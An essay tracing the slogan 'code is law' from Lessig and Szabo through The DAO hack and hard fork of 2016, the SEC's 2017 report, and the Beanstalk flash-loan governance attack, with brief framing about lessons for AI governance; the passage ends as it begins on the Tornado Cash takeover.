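# From "Code Is Law" to Regulation in Crypto, and What It Teaches AI Governance

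## What "code is law" meant and what it left out

"Code is law" is a cryptocurrency slogan for the view that whatever a blockchain program permits is the binding and rightful outcome, so people who trade or organise on a blockchain can do without courts, boards and regulators. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase in 1999, before cryptocurrency existed, as a warning about the power of people who write software. Crypto enthusiasts later turned it into a promise. From 2016 on, after a run of thefts and collapses, crypto projects voted to undo transactions, appointed emergency committees and hired lawyers. Prosecutors brought cases and legislatures passed statutes, some on terms the industry had asked for.

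In February 2026, Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes predicted in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that lawmakers, courts and companies would be tempted to confuse what large language models and autonomous systems can do with what the law allows, as they had been with blockchains. AI companies, like crypto founders, ask the public to rely partly on technical controls and on rules that they write for themselves. How similar the two cases are depends on what the crypto founders believed, and they used "code is law" to express several different beliefs.

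### Ledgers, programs and votes

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, using common rules to agree on its contents. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* compares it to a public register that a city hall keeps on paper, except that every participant's computer holds a copy. Because nobody owns the master copy, nobody can quietly amend it. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, began running in January 2009. In *The Siren Song*, the Wharton School professor Kevin Werbach (2020) explains that computers on its network compete about every ten minutes to add the next batch of transactions and earn bitcoin for winning. Anyone trying to falsify the record would have to compete against everyone else's combined computing power. The record's permanence is therefore statistical, and the longer an entry has stood, the smaller the chance that anyone has altered it. Users can still agree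 to change the rules. A change that splits the ledger unless everyone adopts it is called a hard fork.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them automatically when its conditions are met. In a 2018 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a student gave Lessig the example of a contract that pays 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to anyone who supplies the prime factors of some number. Suppose the number is 2,021. The sponsor writes the program, puts 10 ether into it and publishes it. Anyone can then send it two numbers. The program multiplies them and, if the product is 2,021, transfers the ether to the sender, so the first person to work out 43 and 47 and submit them gets the 10 ether. Nobody has to check the answer by hand, and the sponsor cannot refuse to pay.

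Now suppose the sponsor forgot to exclude the number 1. The pair 1 and 2,021 also passes the test, and someone who has factored nothing collects the money. This is an exploit, a use of a program that its code permits but its makers did not intend, usually to take assets. Real exploits involve far more money and subtler mistakes, but most of the arguments over "code is law" already arise in this example.

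A group can also manage its money and rules through smart contracts and its members' votes, an arrangement called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Ethereum's white paper, which set out the system's design, describes long-term contracts that hold an organization's assets and encode its bylaws. A simpler case is a treasury that lets one officer block another's withdrawals. Members usually vote with governance tokens, which anyone can buy and sell. A member's voting power increases with the number of tokens she holds or other holders delegate to her.

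### A warning that became a promise

In his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig disputed the view that the internet was free by nature. The internet's basic protocols passed data along without identifying the sender or the contents, which made policing hard. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a magazine essay from just after the book, Lessig (2000) pointed out that this was true of only one design, and that companies were already adding layers that could identify users and rate content. He argued that software regulates people much as statutes do, by setting the terms on which they can act, and that somebody always chooses those terms. He worried that the public had no part in the choice. One of his examples was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched users' hard disks and reported back to the company that made it. He proposed that the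 law treat the data as the user's property, so that taking them without permission would be theft. In a magazine column, *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) asked the makers of closed software to publish their "regulations" so that the people under them could choose.

In *Code v2*, the revised edition of his book, Lessig (2006) credits William Mitchell and Joel Reidenberg with the idea that code is law, and grants that code and law differ in important ways. For instance, a pollution rule expresses values that a society has knowingly adopted, while a piece of software may not. Lessig also had little faith in government, and called the American government "a failure" that nobody should trust with anything important. Later crypto enthusiasts held a similar view.

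Three years before Lessig's book, Nick Szabo's *Smart Contracts* (1996) defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the protocols by which the parties carry them out. Szabo called the vending machine its ancestor. The machine takes a coin and releases a drink, and breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. He wanted to make breach of contract expensive in advance, whereas courts punish it afterwards, and he hoped that small firms trading across borders could then depend less on "capricious jurisdictions". But he did not expect the law to disappear. He thought good design could minimize the need for enforcement but not eliminate it. He kept a place for arbitrators, and he regarded the common law of contract as knowledge that might take centuries to rebuild from scratch. Lessig used the vending machine example in his MIT lecture.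 If the can holds gasoline instead of Dr Pepper, he argued, the seller has breached an unwritten term that the drink is safe, however well the machine worked.

Ethereum made Szabo's idea practical from 2015, and "code is law" became an early slogan there. Rhea Myers's *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* traces how the phrase slipped from a description of how software constrains people into a norm under which whatever the software produces is correct. The Block's *The unbearable memeness of being* (2019) more harshly criticized enthusiasts who took a line from Lessig's book and concluded that software could replace human systems. This reading became more rigid in 2016, when an attacker drained an Ethereum fund called The DAO and most of the network adopted a hard fork to take the money back. A minority kept the unaltered ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence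 rules out reversing a transaction for any reason, and its *Code is Law* calls a contract's code the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain, with no refunds unless somebody programmed them in advance.

Interviewed in Dávila, De Filippi and Lessig (2023), *¿El código sigue siendo ley?*, Lessig admitted he felt a little guilty when he heard defendants in crypto prosecutions appeal to his phrase "code is law". His answer was that code is law but not the only law, and that a defendant whose program allowed what the securities regulator forbids is still in legal trouble.

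### Three claims under one slogan

"Code is law" can be a descriptive claim that code regulates behaviour, a moral claim that a program's result is the rightful one, or a legal claim that courts have no authority over that result.

The descriptive claim can be true while the moral and legal claims are both false. The person who sent 1 and 2,021 collected 10 ether because the program's conditions were met, and the sponsor can't reverse the transfer by protesting, so the descriptive claim is true here. But it is still unclear who ought to have the money, because the sponsor offered a reward for finding factors and the claimant found none. The legal outcome is open too. A judge might order the claimant to repay, or she might decide that the sponsor got what he wrote. An order to repay would bind the claimant but leave the ledger unchanged.

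Ethereum Classic's own supporters have argued that ordinary law still applies to people who use the chain. In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, Arvicco (2016) compares "code is law" to the law of gravity: a man who pushes a piano out of a window and kills a passer-by cannot defend himself by saying that he broke no law of physics. Arvicco refers people to the legal system for theft and other disputes. In *People Are Bound by Law, Ethereum Classic Is Not*, McIntyre (2023) says that law will continue to decide matters of tax, stolen keys, custody and inheritance. But the grander idea that code could replace law persists. The Ethereum Classic page that accepts the pursuit of thieves off the chain also looks forward to "virtual jurisdictions" that operate over national legal systems and sometimes replace them.

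The moral claim is that anything the code and the market structure permit is legitimate. Other Internet's *Crypto's Three-Body Problem* reports that many crypto users believe this, though they rarely put it so bluntly. The best support for it is consent. Ethereum Classic argues that people choose which contracts to use and, in choosing, accept whatever logic the contracts contain. But most users cannot read the code and rely on a description of it, and Szabo warned in 1996 about "smart fine print", actions of the software that one party never sees. Even a skilled reader who overlooks a bug has not chosen the bug. Consent is a better argument between professional traders who know that their rivals are hunting for flaws, but a poor one for someone who put in savings because a website described the product as a deposit.

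The legal claim has a practical basis, because a court cannot directly edit a public blockchain, but it can reach people. Hinkes (2021) examined how projects try to hold users to a program's outcome, which he calls "code deference," through obscured identities, in-house dispute systems, waivers and promises not to sue. He concluded that none of these was likely to prevent a lawsuit without significant legal reform. Lessig added in the 2023 interview that a government can close the exchanges where people trade coins for ordinary money, or pursue anyone with a suspiciously large electricity bill. Governments therefore have some power over a blockchain, though they may not exercise it efficiently.

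### The case for the idea

Defenders of "code is law" have better arguments than the slogan suggests, starting with predictability. Werbach compares a blockchain to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. A promise is more reliable when its maker has given up the power to break it. Reversible payments also require everyone to trust whoever can reverse them. Werbach quotes Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, who observed that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes and therefore cannot offer completely irreversible payments.

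Another argument concerns favouritism. A July 2016 manifesto, which Ethereum Classic (2023) reproduces in part, claims that a participant's ethnicity, social standing and friends make no difference to a blockchain. Arvicco used this idea to question anyone who wants "the community" to undo thefts. Who decides that a transaction was theft? Where is the body of law, and how does one appeal? If the community makes an exception once, why for this victim, and whose friend does one have to be? These are good questions, but they count much more against improvised justice by vote than against courts, which have a body of law and appeals.

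*Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024) makes the most careful version of the fairness argument. On an ordinary online platform, the company rules by code: it writes the software, changes it at will and isn't bound by it. A public blockchain offers a "rule of code", in which the same rules apply to everyone and nobody can change them without the users' agreement. The same design makes a blockchain resistant to censorship, because there is no operator whom a government can order to remove an entry. This matters most where officials are corrupt or courts are weak. Lessig told the MIT students that self-enforcing contracts could benefit people in developing countries who cannot count on a court, or a party in Rwanda contracting with one in Alaska.

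The promise that nobody would need to trust officials holds up less well. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Balancing Code and Law* finds that power often passes to core developers, large token holders and the firms that run the infrastructure. Myers describes attackers who gained a majority of the computing power on Ethereum Classic and used it to rewrite more than a thousand blocks of its ledger. The software allowed this, and the chain's developers responded by hiring lawyers.

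### What a program does not do

An institutional safeguard is a check carried out by people with defined powers and duties, such as judges, board members, auditors, insurers or regulators. They interpret what the parties intended, correct mistakes, assign responsibility and act in emergencies, none of which a smart contract does by itself.

A court judging the factoring prize would ask what the sponsor meant by "factors," but the program only checks whether the product is 2,021. Other Internet describes a real example of the same gap at the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names. Token holders voted on whether to remove a director of its foundation. Many expected him to abstain, but he was the largest delegate and voted to keep himself in office. Without his votes, he would have been removed. The group's constitution did not mention conflicts of interest, and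 there was no judge to decide what it implied.

Immutability makes a smart contract's promises easier to believe and its mistakes harder to fix. Werbach worries that everybody may agree an outcome is harmful and yet nobody may be able to do anything about it. A programmer can write in a spending cap or a waiting period, but these guard only against the kinds of error she has thought of. No contract foresees everything, but a court can fill the gaps in a paper one afterwards.

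A ledger shows which key signed a transaction, but not whether responsibility for the loss should fall on the sponsor who wrote a bad test, the auditor who passed it or the claimant who took advantage of it. McIntyre concedes a similar limit for property, that a blockchain can establish who controls a token representing a house, but only the law can establish who owns the house.

The contrast with the state is sharpest in emergencies. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the American authorities decided on their own to guarantee its deposits. Other Internet notes that the users of a robbed protocol have no such rescuer and can restore their funds only if an overwhelming majority agrees to a fork. Some blockchain systems have since set up a security council, a small group authorised to change the system quickly in an emergency. This helps by adding an institutional safeguard. But institutions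 can be slow or captured, and Lessig's low opinion of his own government is a reminder that the people in charge may not act well.

### Code as a source of law

Preston Byrne, a technology lawyer with more than ten years in crypto, takes a middle position in his December 2023 essay *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law*. DeFi, or decentralized finance, is trading and lending through smart contracts. Byrne rejects the slogan even in Lessig's sense. He argues that a site owner who bans a user acts lawfully but makes no law, like a householder who has a trespasser removed from a cookout. But he thinks that contracts nobody can stop, and the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use such systems, are changing what judges and legislators must consider. He adds code to the view of Werner Menski, a scholar of overlapping legal systems, that law is a blend of many ingredients,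 including some that Western lawyers would not call legal. Byrne's evidence is a French ruling from the week before the essay, which by his account excused the hack of the protocol Platypus Finance as well-meant, although American prosecutors had treated similar conduct as a felony.

One ruling is thin support, and it may show only that a judge took the code into account as a fact. Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, give code a smaller role than Byrne does, arguing that legal authority flows only from law to code. They point to the 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states, which define technical "control" of a digital record and give certain buyers who have it clean title. The buyer's title comes from the statute, even though the software establishes control. Byrne uses "source" more loosely, roughly as one might say that trade custom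 is a source of commercial law. In an actual dispute, the two views lead to similar results. Under either, the person who collected 10 ether for the numbers 1 and 2,021 could argue that the published code was the whole offer, and might even win, but a judge would decide.

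## The DAO, 2016: a theft, a reversal and the first regulator's report

The first expensive test of "code is law" came in June 2016, when someone exploited a bug to take about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. Under the fund's terms, its code overrode any description of it, so the attacker could at least argue that the transfer was fair. Less than five weeks later, Ethereum's developers changed Ethereum to return the investors' ether. Most of the network's miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, adopted the change. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, concluded that The DAO's tokens had been securities, subject to the same laws as company shares.

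### A fund without managers

Slock.it, a small German company, wrote the software for The DAO, a fund that could finance the company's own project and other people's. Slock.it hoped to build locks that a homeowner could open remotely for a paying guest. According to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, a history that draws on investors' online discussions, anyone could send ether to the contract for 28 days from 30 April 2016 and receive tokens, at first 100 for each ether. Token holders would then vote on proposals and share in whatever the projects earned. According to Junion (2021), in *The DAO hack*, a vote counted only if holders of at least a fifth of all tokens took part, and the program then paid out the money for approved proposals automatically. Members of an outvoted minority could "split", taking their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The one human checkpoint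 was a group of twelve curators, including Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, who approved the recipients of any payment.

People put in about 12 million ether, roughly 14 percent of all ether at the time. It was worth about $150 million during the sale and about $250 million by mid-June, because the price of ether had risen. Gerard, in *The DAO*, counts 11,000 investors, while DuPont estimates between 10,000 and 20,000. Christoph Jentzsch, the lead developer, had expected to raise $5 million and later regretted not setting a cap.

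The fund's front page advertised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Bitcoin Magazine's *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights* reproduces the fund's terms, under which buyers agreed that "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation" if a plain-English explanation conflicted with the program. But on its page for the source code, the company Slock.it wrote that "contract" was only a programming term and that using the code did not in itself create a legally binding contract anywhere. It also warned that issuing tokens might count as selling securities, which the sales website denied.

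Writing just after the theft, the magazine's legal analyst answered "maybe" to the question of whether a court would enforce any of these terms. An investor could buy tokens without seeing the terms, and a document that disclaims being a contract is an awkward basis for holding anyone to it. The clause about the code also mentioned only the "creation" of tokens, and the theft was a withdrawal. So even The DAO, the purest case of "code is law" yet built, had not clearly got its investors to agree to that principle.

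### How the money got out

The attacker used the split function. To let a holder leave, the program calculated her share of the fund, moved that much ether to a child DAO, paid her any reward she was owed and only then deleted her tokens. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the theft to this order of steps. The program calculated the share roughly as follows:

$$\text{ether moved} = \text{holder's tokens} \times \frac{\text{ether in the fund}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

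It recorded the fraction on the right once for each split proposal, so the fraction did not fall as money left.

Take a small fund with 10,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens. The attacker owns 1,000 tokens, which entitle her to 10 ether. She holds them through a smart contract of her own, which matters because on Ethereum a payment to a contract can also set off that contract's code, and the payer's program waits until this code has finished. The theft then goes like this:

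1. The attacker's contract asks to split. The fund's program finds 1,000 tokens next to its name and moves 10 ether to the child DAO.
2. Before deleting the tokens, the program sends the reward payment, which sets off the code in the attacker's contract.
3. That code asks to split again. The books still show 1,000 tokens, so the program moves another 10 ether and sends another reward payment.
4. After 30 rounds the attacker's contract stops asking. The 30 unfinished requests now run to their end, and the program deletes the tokens.

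| Moment | Attacker's tokens on the books | Ether moved out | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first request | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| After round 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
| After round 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 9,980 |
| After round 30 | 1,000 | 300 | 9,700 |
| After all requests finish | 0 | 300 | 9,700 |

The other holders still have 999,000 tokens, which should be worth 9,990 ether, but the fund has only 9,700, so they have lost 290 ether. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy, because the second request enters the program before the first has finished. The fix is to delete the tokens before making any payment. The second request would then pay out nothing, because the balance would already be zero.

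The attacker used only steps that the program allowed, without forging a signature or stealing a password. For this reason, some people denied that it was theft.

### Warnings that nobody could act on

Experts had warned the public about The DAO for three weeks. On 26 May, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) argued in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* that the fund's voting rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real opinions. For instance, an investor who voted no could not split off until the vote was over, so opponents of a bad proposal did better to leave than to vote it down. Zamfir was one of The DAO's curators. The paper dealt with incentives and did not cover the bug that the attacker used, but its call for a pause had wide support.

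The bug became public on 9 June, when the developer Peter Vessenes described it in a blog post. "Your smart contract is probably vulnerable to being emptied," he wrote, unless its programmers had been very careful about how they tracked balances. Developers of another project, MakerDAO, confirmed that the attack worked on their own contract and alerted The DAO's developers, and Slock.it wrote a fix. On 12 June its chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, announced that no DAO funds were at risk. By DuPont's account this was technically true, and Tual later regretted it. The company was also reassured by The DAO's built-in delays, which stopped anyone from getting money out of the system before 15 July. The attack on The DAO began on 17 June.

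A known flaw stayed open for eight days partly because Slock.it and others searched the live code for this kind of bug and wrongly concluded that there was none. Even if they had found it, they could not have fixed it that week, because nobody could edit the running program. Moving to a corrected version required a vote of token holders after a two-week review, and Tual said that miners would have to approve it too. Slock.it had also been insisting that it neither owned nor ran The DAO, a position that suited its hope of becoming The DAO's first paid contractor.

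The manager of an ordinary fund who read Vessenes's post could have suspended withdrawals the same afternoon. Tual's announcement suggests that she might have chosen not to, but she would then have had to answer for that decision.

### Five weeks to a hard fork

A Reddit user raised the first public alarm, writing, "I think TheDAO is getting drained right now." Over about six hours the attacker moved 3,689,577 ether, about 30 percent of the fund, into a child DAO. The price of ether fell from $21.50 to about $15. At the lower price, the stolen ether was worth about $55 million.

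The attacker could not spend the stolen ether yet. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, told users the same day that a new child DAO had to stay open for about 27 days before any ether could leave. After that, the attacker would need to make a proposal and wait two more weeks. This delay, built into The DAO's code, gave everyone else about 41 days to decide what to do.

A volunteer group called Robin Hood, which included the Ethereum developer Alex Van de Sande, planned to use the same bug to drain the remaining 70 percent of The DAO's funds and return it to the investors. Its first attempt failed when Van de Sande's internet connection in Rio de Janeiro went down half an hour before a deadline. Four days later, copycats began to drain the fund. Large investors donated tokens to the group, which gave it 6 million and sped up its withdrawals, and it secured about 7.2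 million ether. The rescue is awkward for anyone who takes "code is law" as a moral claim, because the rescuers and the thief exploited the same bug. If the code alone determines who deserves the money, the rescuers had as good a right to keep 7.2 million ether as the thief had to keep 3.6 million.

On the day of the theft, Buterin also relayed a proposal for a soft fork, a tightening of the rules under which miners would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its child DAOs. This would freeze the money while people argued, without reversing any transactions. Szilágyi (2016) explained a week later in *DAO Wars* that miners would decide by vote and that the freeze would affect every child DAO, including the thief's.

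On one mining pool, miners with three-quarters of the computing power had not voted on the soft fork. Miners with about 57,400 units of computing power supported it, those with 17,200 opposed it, and those with 229,200 had not voted. In a forum thread, *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016), a user asked why the pool should use all of its power to support the wishes of 19 percent, and another replied that this was what democracy meant.

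The plan collapsed on 28 June after three researchers, including Sirer, pointed out a technical flaw. A miner could learn whether a transaction touched The DAO only by running it. If it did, the miner would have to discard it and could not collect a fee. An attacker could therefore flood the network with long calculations that ended at The DAO without paying anything.

The remaining option was a hard fork, and there was little time to carry it out. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the plan on 15 July on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that paid for much of Ethereum's development. At block 1,920,000 the software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its child DAOs to a new contract, from which holders could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The record of the theft stayed in the ledger, although news reports often described the fork as rewriting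 history. The fork moved the balances by a command that no account holder had signed.

The foundation gauged community opinion with Carbonvote, a website that counted one vote per ether. Nixo, in *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)*, reports that over 85 percent of the votes were for the fork, and Junion puts it at 87 percent. Turnout was only 4.5 percent of ether, according to Buterin (2017) in *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, so holders of about 4 percent of the currency voted yes. A proposal inside The DAO would have failed at that turnout. The deciding count was also due at block 1,894,000, which the network would normally reach about a day after Wilcke's post.

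The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners were working on the new chain, a separate figure from the vote of ether holders. CoinDesk's *DAO Stakeholders Begin Withdrawing Their Ethers* reported that investors had taken out about 43 percent of the money within hours. The software could not settle every claim because the splits had left some balances that no simple formula fitted, so about 463,000 ether, worth nearly $6 million, went to the curators. Wilcke instructed them to distribute this money "as appropriate".

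### The case for the fork and the case against it

Some miners kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held one ether before the fork now held one on each chain. The thief had nothing on the new chain but kept about 3.6 million ether on the old one. In September, *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) valued all of Ethereum Classic at $119 million and the thief's share at about $7 million.

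The dissenters argued that Ethereum had worked properly and that only one badly written program running on it had failed. Investors in that program had received written warnings that the software was experimental. If the network rescued them, programmers would have less reason to be careful with later contracts, and the owners of those that failed would ask for the same help. If developers could change the ledger for a good cause, they could also change it for a bad one, or under government pressure. The people who pressed for the fork were not neutral, since several of the foundation's leading figures were curators of The DAO or had money in it, as both Morris and Gerard point out.

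In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether through a feature of the code and described a fork as seizure of legitimate property. The letter's signature was invalid, so it was probably a hoax or a provocation, but a vocal minority of users agreed with its argument.

Supporters of the fork answered that the investors had plainly not meant to give their savings to whoever found the bug, and that taking the money was probably a crime. They thought a community could agree on an exception without giving up its rules. They also argued that the thief would have held about 5 percent of all ether, and that losses across 14 percent of the currency might have ruined a network that was a year old. Finally, because the waiting period had trapped the money, the fork could return it without undoing any innocent person's trade. That would not have been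 possible if the thief had sold the ether on the first day.

This last point makes the fork easier to defend than a general power to reverse transactions, and it partly answers the worry about precedent. Ethereum has not repeated the rescue. When a mistake in Parity, a popular wallet program, locked up more than 500,000 ether in November 2017, the owners asked for a similar repair and never got it. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* describes a poll three years after the fork about how much stolen ether would justify another fork. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63 percent said that intervention was never acceptable. But this restraint does not answer the dissenters' complaint about favouritism, because the DAO's investors got their money back, Parity's users did not, and no rule written beforehand explains the difference.

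Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, judges the fork more favorably in The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. He calls it a defining moment that brought the community together, whereas similar trials divided other chains. That description is generous, since the fork split Ethereum in two, although the larger chain prospered.

### Who decided

Wilcke wrote that neither the foundation nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. This was true in the narrow sense that nobody could force a miner to install the new software, but a fairly small number of people shaped every choice everyone else had.

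Within hours of the theft, a member of the foundation gathered leading developers in a private chat channel, where they began to plan a response. Developers later wrote the fork, picked the block at which it would happen and chose a website to measure opinion by vote. The vote was not binding, but it determined the default setting in Geth, the foundation's version of the Ethereum software, and defaults have a strong influence when most users never change them.

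Exchanges had a different kind of power because they controlled trading. On the first day, the programmers asked them to halt trading to stop the thief from selling. Some objected that a halt would spread panic and might breach their duties to customers, but the major ones gave in. Exchanges could also thwart the developers. Poloniex began trading Ethereum Classic within days of the fork, which gave the old coin a price and its miners an income. When the Robin Hood group later sent 2.9 million of the old coins to Poloniex to sell and push the price down, Poloniex let the group convert 14 percent and froze the rest before returning it.

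Miners put the decision into effect, and 85 percent of them adopted the fork. That share is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, though it looks like a much stronger mandate than the ether holders' vote. A miner's coins are worth something only if other people use the same chain, so a miner who disliked the fork but expected everyone else to accept it had good reason to accept it too. The foundation reinforced that expectation when Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed its resources to the new chain, citing the vote and the number of companies that had adopted it.

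None of these groups had a written mandate. No document specified who could declare an emergency, how much support was enough, whether a curator with money at stake should step aside, or where the losing side could appeal. DuPont sees this as a return to old habits, with well-connected people negotiating in private and "nary a line of code in sight". They arguably reached a good result. Galaxy's *Ethereum Governance* describes core developers' move since then to a more regular process built around weekly calls. Other blockchain projects later wrote emergency powers into their rules.

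### The SEC's report

The fork gave investors their ether back but did not settle whether anyone should have sold them the tokens. The SEC's enforcement division looked into this, and the agency published its conclusions on 25 July 2017. By then many others had copied The DAO's way of raising money. In 2017, entrepreneurs raised about $3.7 billion through 235 public token sales.

Unless an exemption applies, American law requires anyone who offers a security to the public to register the offer, which means disclosing the facts an investor needs. Securities include shares, bonds and a broader category called the "investment contract". The Supreme Court set the test for an investment contract in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a company that sold strips of Florida orange grove. Most buyers were not farmers. They left the growing and selling to a firm connected with the seller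 and waited for their share of the proceeds. The court held that they had bought an investment, regardless of how the deeds described it. Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect to profit from the efforts of others.

The investment of money was easy to establish because investors had paid in ether, and courts had long accepted that "money" includes other things of value. The SEC could point to a common enterprise because a single pool held everyone's ether and all would share in its gains, though its report spent little time on this part. The expectation of profit came from The DAO's own promotion, which presented it as a for-profit fund that would back projects in exchange for a return.

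The SEC found that The DAO met the fourth part of the test, profits from the efforts of others, because investors relied on Slock.it, its founders and the curators. This was the hard part to establish because The DAO was designed for token holders to run the fund by voting. Their profits would then come from their own efforts, as in a partnership whose members all take part in the business. But the SEC found that Slock.it had designed and promoted the fund, answered questions and planned to submit the first big proposal. The curators decided which proposals reached a vote and in what order, and they could halve the required turnout.

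The agency added that thousands of scattered investors using pseudonyms could hardly join together to exercise real control, citing as evidence their inability to deal with the theft without help from Slock.it and others.

A later project could avoid the first of these reasons by dropping its curators, but the second would apply to almost any DAO with a large and anonymous membership, however freely its members vote. A defender of The DAO could reply that its holders had more say than most shareholders, who rarely vote on individual investments and cannot leave with their portion of the company's assets. No court weighed that reply, because the SEC published its view as an investigative report and sued nobody.

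The SEC (2017) decided against charges "in light of the facts and circumstances", which it did not list, and said it was making no findings of violations. The fork had already repaid most investors, which may have influenced the decision. The agency instead cautioned the industry that the securities laws applied whether the issuer was a company or a decentralized organization, and whether buyers paid in dollars or in virtual currency. It also warned that platforms on which people traded such tokens might have to register as exchanges.

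## Three attacks on voting by token, 2022 to 2024

Despite the SEC's doubts about token holders' real control, DAOs went on to manage large sums by token vote. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that their treasuries held more than $30 billion. Many newer DAOs reused voting code that others had tested, which made bugs like The DAO's less likely. But at Beanstalk in 2022, Tornado Cash in 2023 and Compound in 2024, someone won a vote that the software counted correctly and that other members regarded as an attack.

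### How a token vote works

A proposal usually consists of a written description and code for the blockchain to run. Only someone with enough tokens, whether owned or delegated to them, can submit one. After a delay, the program takes a snapshot of everyone's voting power, so tokens bought later do not count. Voting then lasts several days. The proposal passes if more tokens vote for it than against it and turnout reaches a minimum called the quorum. Many DAOs add a timelock, a wait of perhaps two days in which members can inspect what they have approved. Then the code runs. Members often debate a proposal on a forum first, but the final vote is often the only compulsory step.

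Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens worth $5 each, and its treasury holds $20 million in other currencies. The quorum is 4 percent, or 400,000 tokens. If holders vote 5 percent of the tokens, which is typical, 250,001 tokens are enough to win. An attacker who wants to outvote all the usual voters needs just over 500,000 tokens, which cost about $2.5 million. Even if the theft makes her tokens worthless, she gains about $17.5 million.

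In practice, her buying would push up the price, and other members might notice and vote to stop her. Still, some real DAOs have offered a similar potential payoff. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in March 2024 the treasury of Ampleforth, a currency project, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes, even without counting the project's own tokens.

### Beanstalk: renting a majority

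Beanstalk issued a stablecoin called the bean and gave voting power to people who deposited beans or certain other assets. A shortcut for urgent repairs allowed two-thirds of the votes to put a proposal into effect immediately once it was 24 hours old.

Beanstalk's three founders described the attack at an online town hall on 17 April 2022, the day it happened. A few days earlier, the attacker had deposited about 212,000 beans, enough to earn the right to make proposals. On 16 April the attacker submitted two, which looked like duplicate requests to send 250,000 beans to Ukraine. A little over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. In that same transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received 67 percent of the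 votes, passed the proposal, withdrew everybody's assets and repaid the loan.

The attacker paid little to borrow the votes. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives one part of the loan as 350 million DAI, a stablecoin worth about a dollar, and Rekt's *Beanstalk* lists a repayment of 350,315,000, which makes the fee 0.09 percent. At the same rate, the repayments in two other stablecoins imply loans of 500 million and 150 million, and the fees on all three come to $900,000. The attacker kept about $76 million. Reports often put the loss at $182 million because they include the value of the beans.

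A higher threshold would not have helped much. Imagine a simpler fund in which every dollar deposited carries one vote. If honest members have deposited $S$ dollars and a proposal needs a share $q$ of the votes, a borrower has to deposit an amount $x$ such that

$$\frac{x}{S+x} = q, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{q}{1-q}\,S$$

With a two-thirds threshold, $x$ is twice $S$. To rob a fund of $100 million, she borrows $200 million and pays a fee of $180,000. With a 99 percent threshold, she would need to borrow $9.9 billion and pay about $8.9 million. She would still come out $91 million ahead, if lenders had $9.9 billion available. But if the fund counted only votes that members had held since the day before, a flash loan would be useless, because it must be repaid within the same transaction.

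The founders drew the same conclusion at the town hall, but they had heard about the danger earlier. The Verge Today's *Beanstalk dismissed governance attacks lost 182 million* reports that it came up on the project's chat server in February and in at least one public question session with the founders. The founders also admitted that the Ukraine proposals had seemed odd to them because they were the first that the development team had not known about in advance. They did not look further because they thought the voting system was secure.

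The 24-hour wait had therefore given them time to act. After the theft, they used their owner's privileges to pause the program and remove its voting system, which they could have done a day earlier if anyone had worked out what the proposals did.

Responsibility was less clear. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the auditing firm Omniscia said that the attacked code differed from the code it had reviewed. The founders replied that the emergency shortcut had been there since launch. They also denied being Beanstalk's leaders and said responsibility for the open-source experiment was shared. Yet they gave up their anonymity, called the attack a crime and reported it to the FBI. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the project also offered the thief a $1.8 million reward for returning 90 percent of the money.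 *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that Beanstalk later added a multisig wallet, which needs several people's signatures, as a human check on the code.

### Tornado Cash: approving the wrong code

The Beanstalk thief sent the proceeds through Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that mixes deposits to hide where they came from. The American government imposed sanctions on it a few months later. In May 2023, an attacker took over Tornado Cash's DAO.

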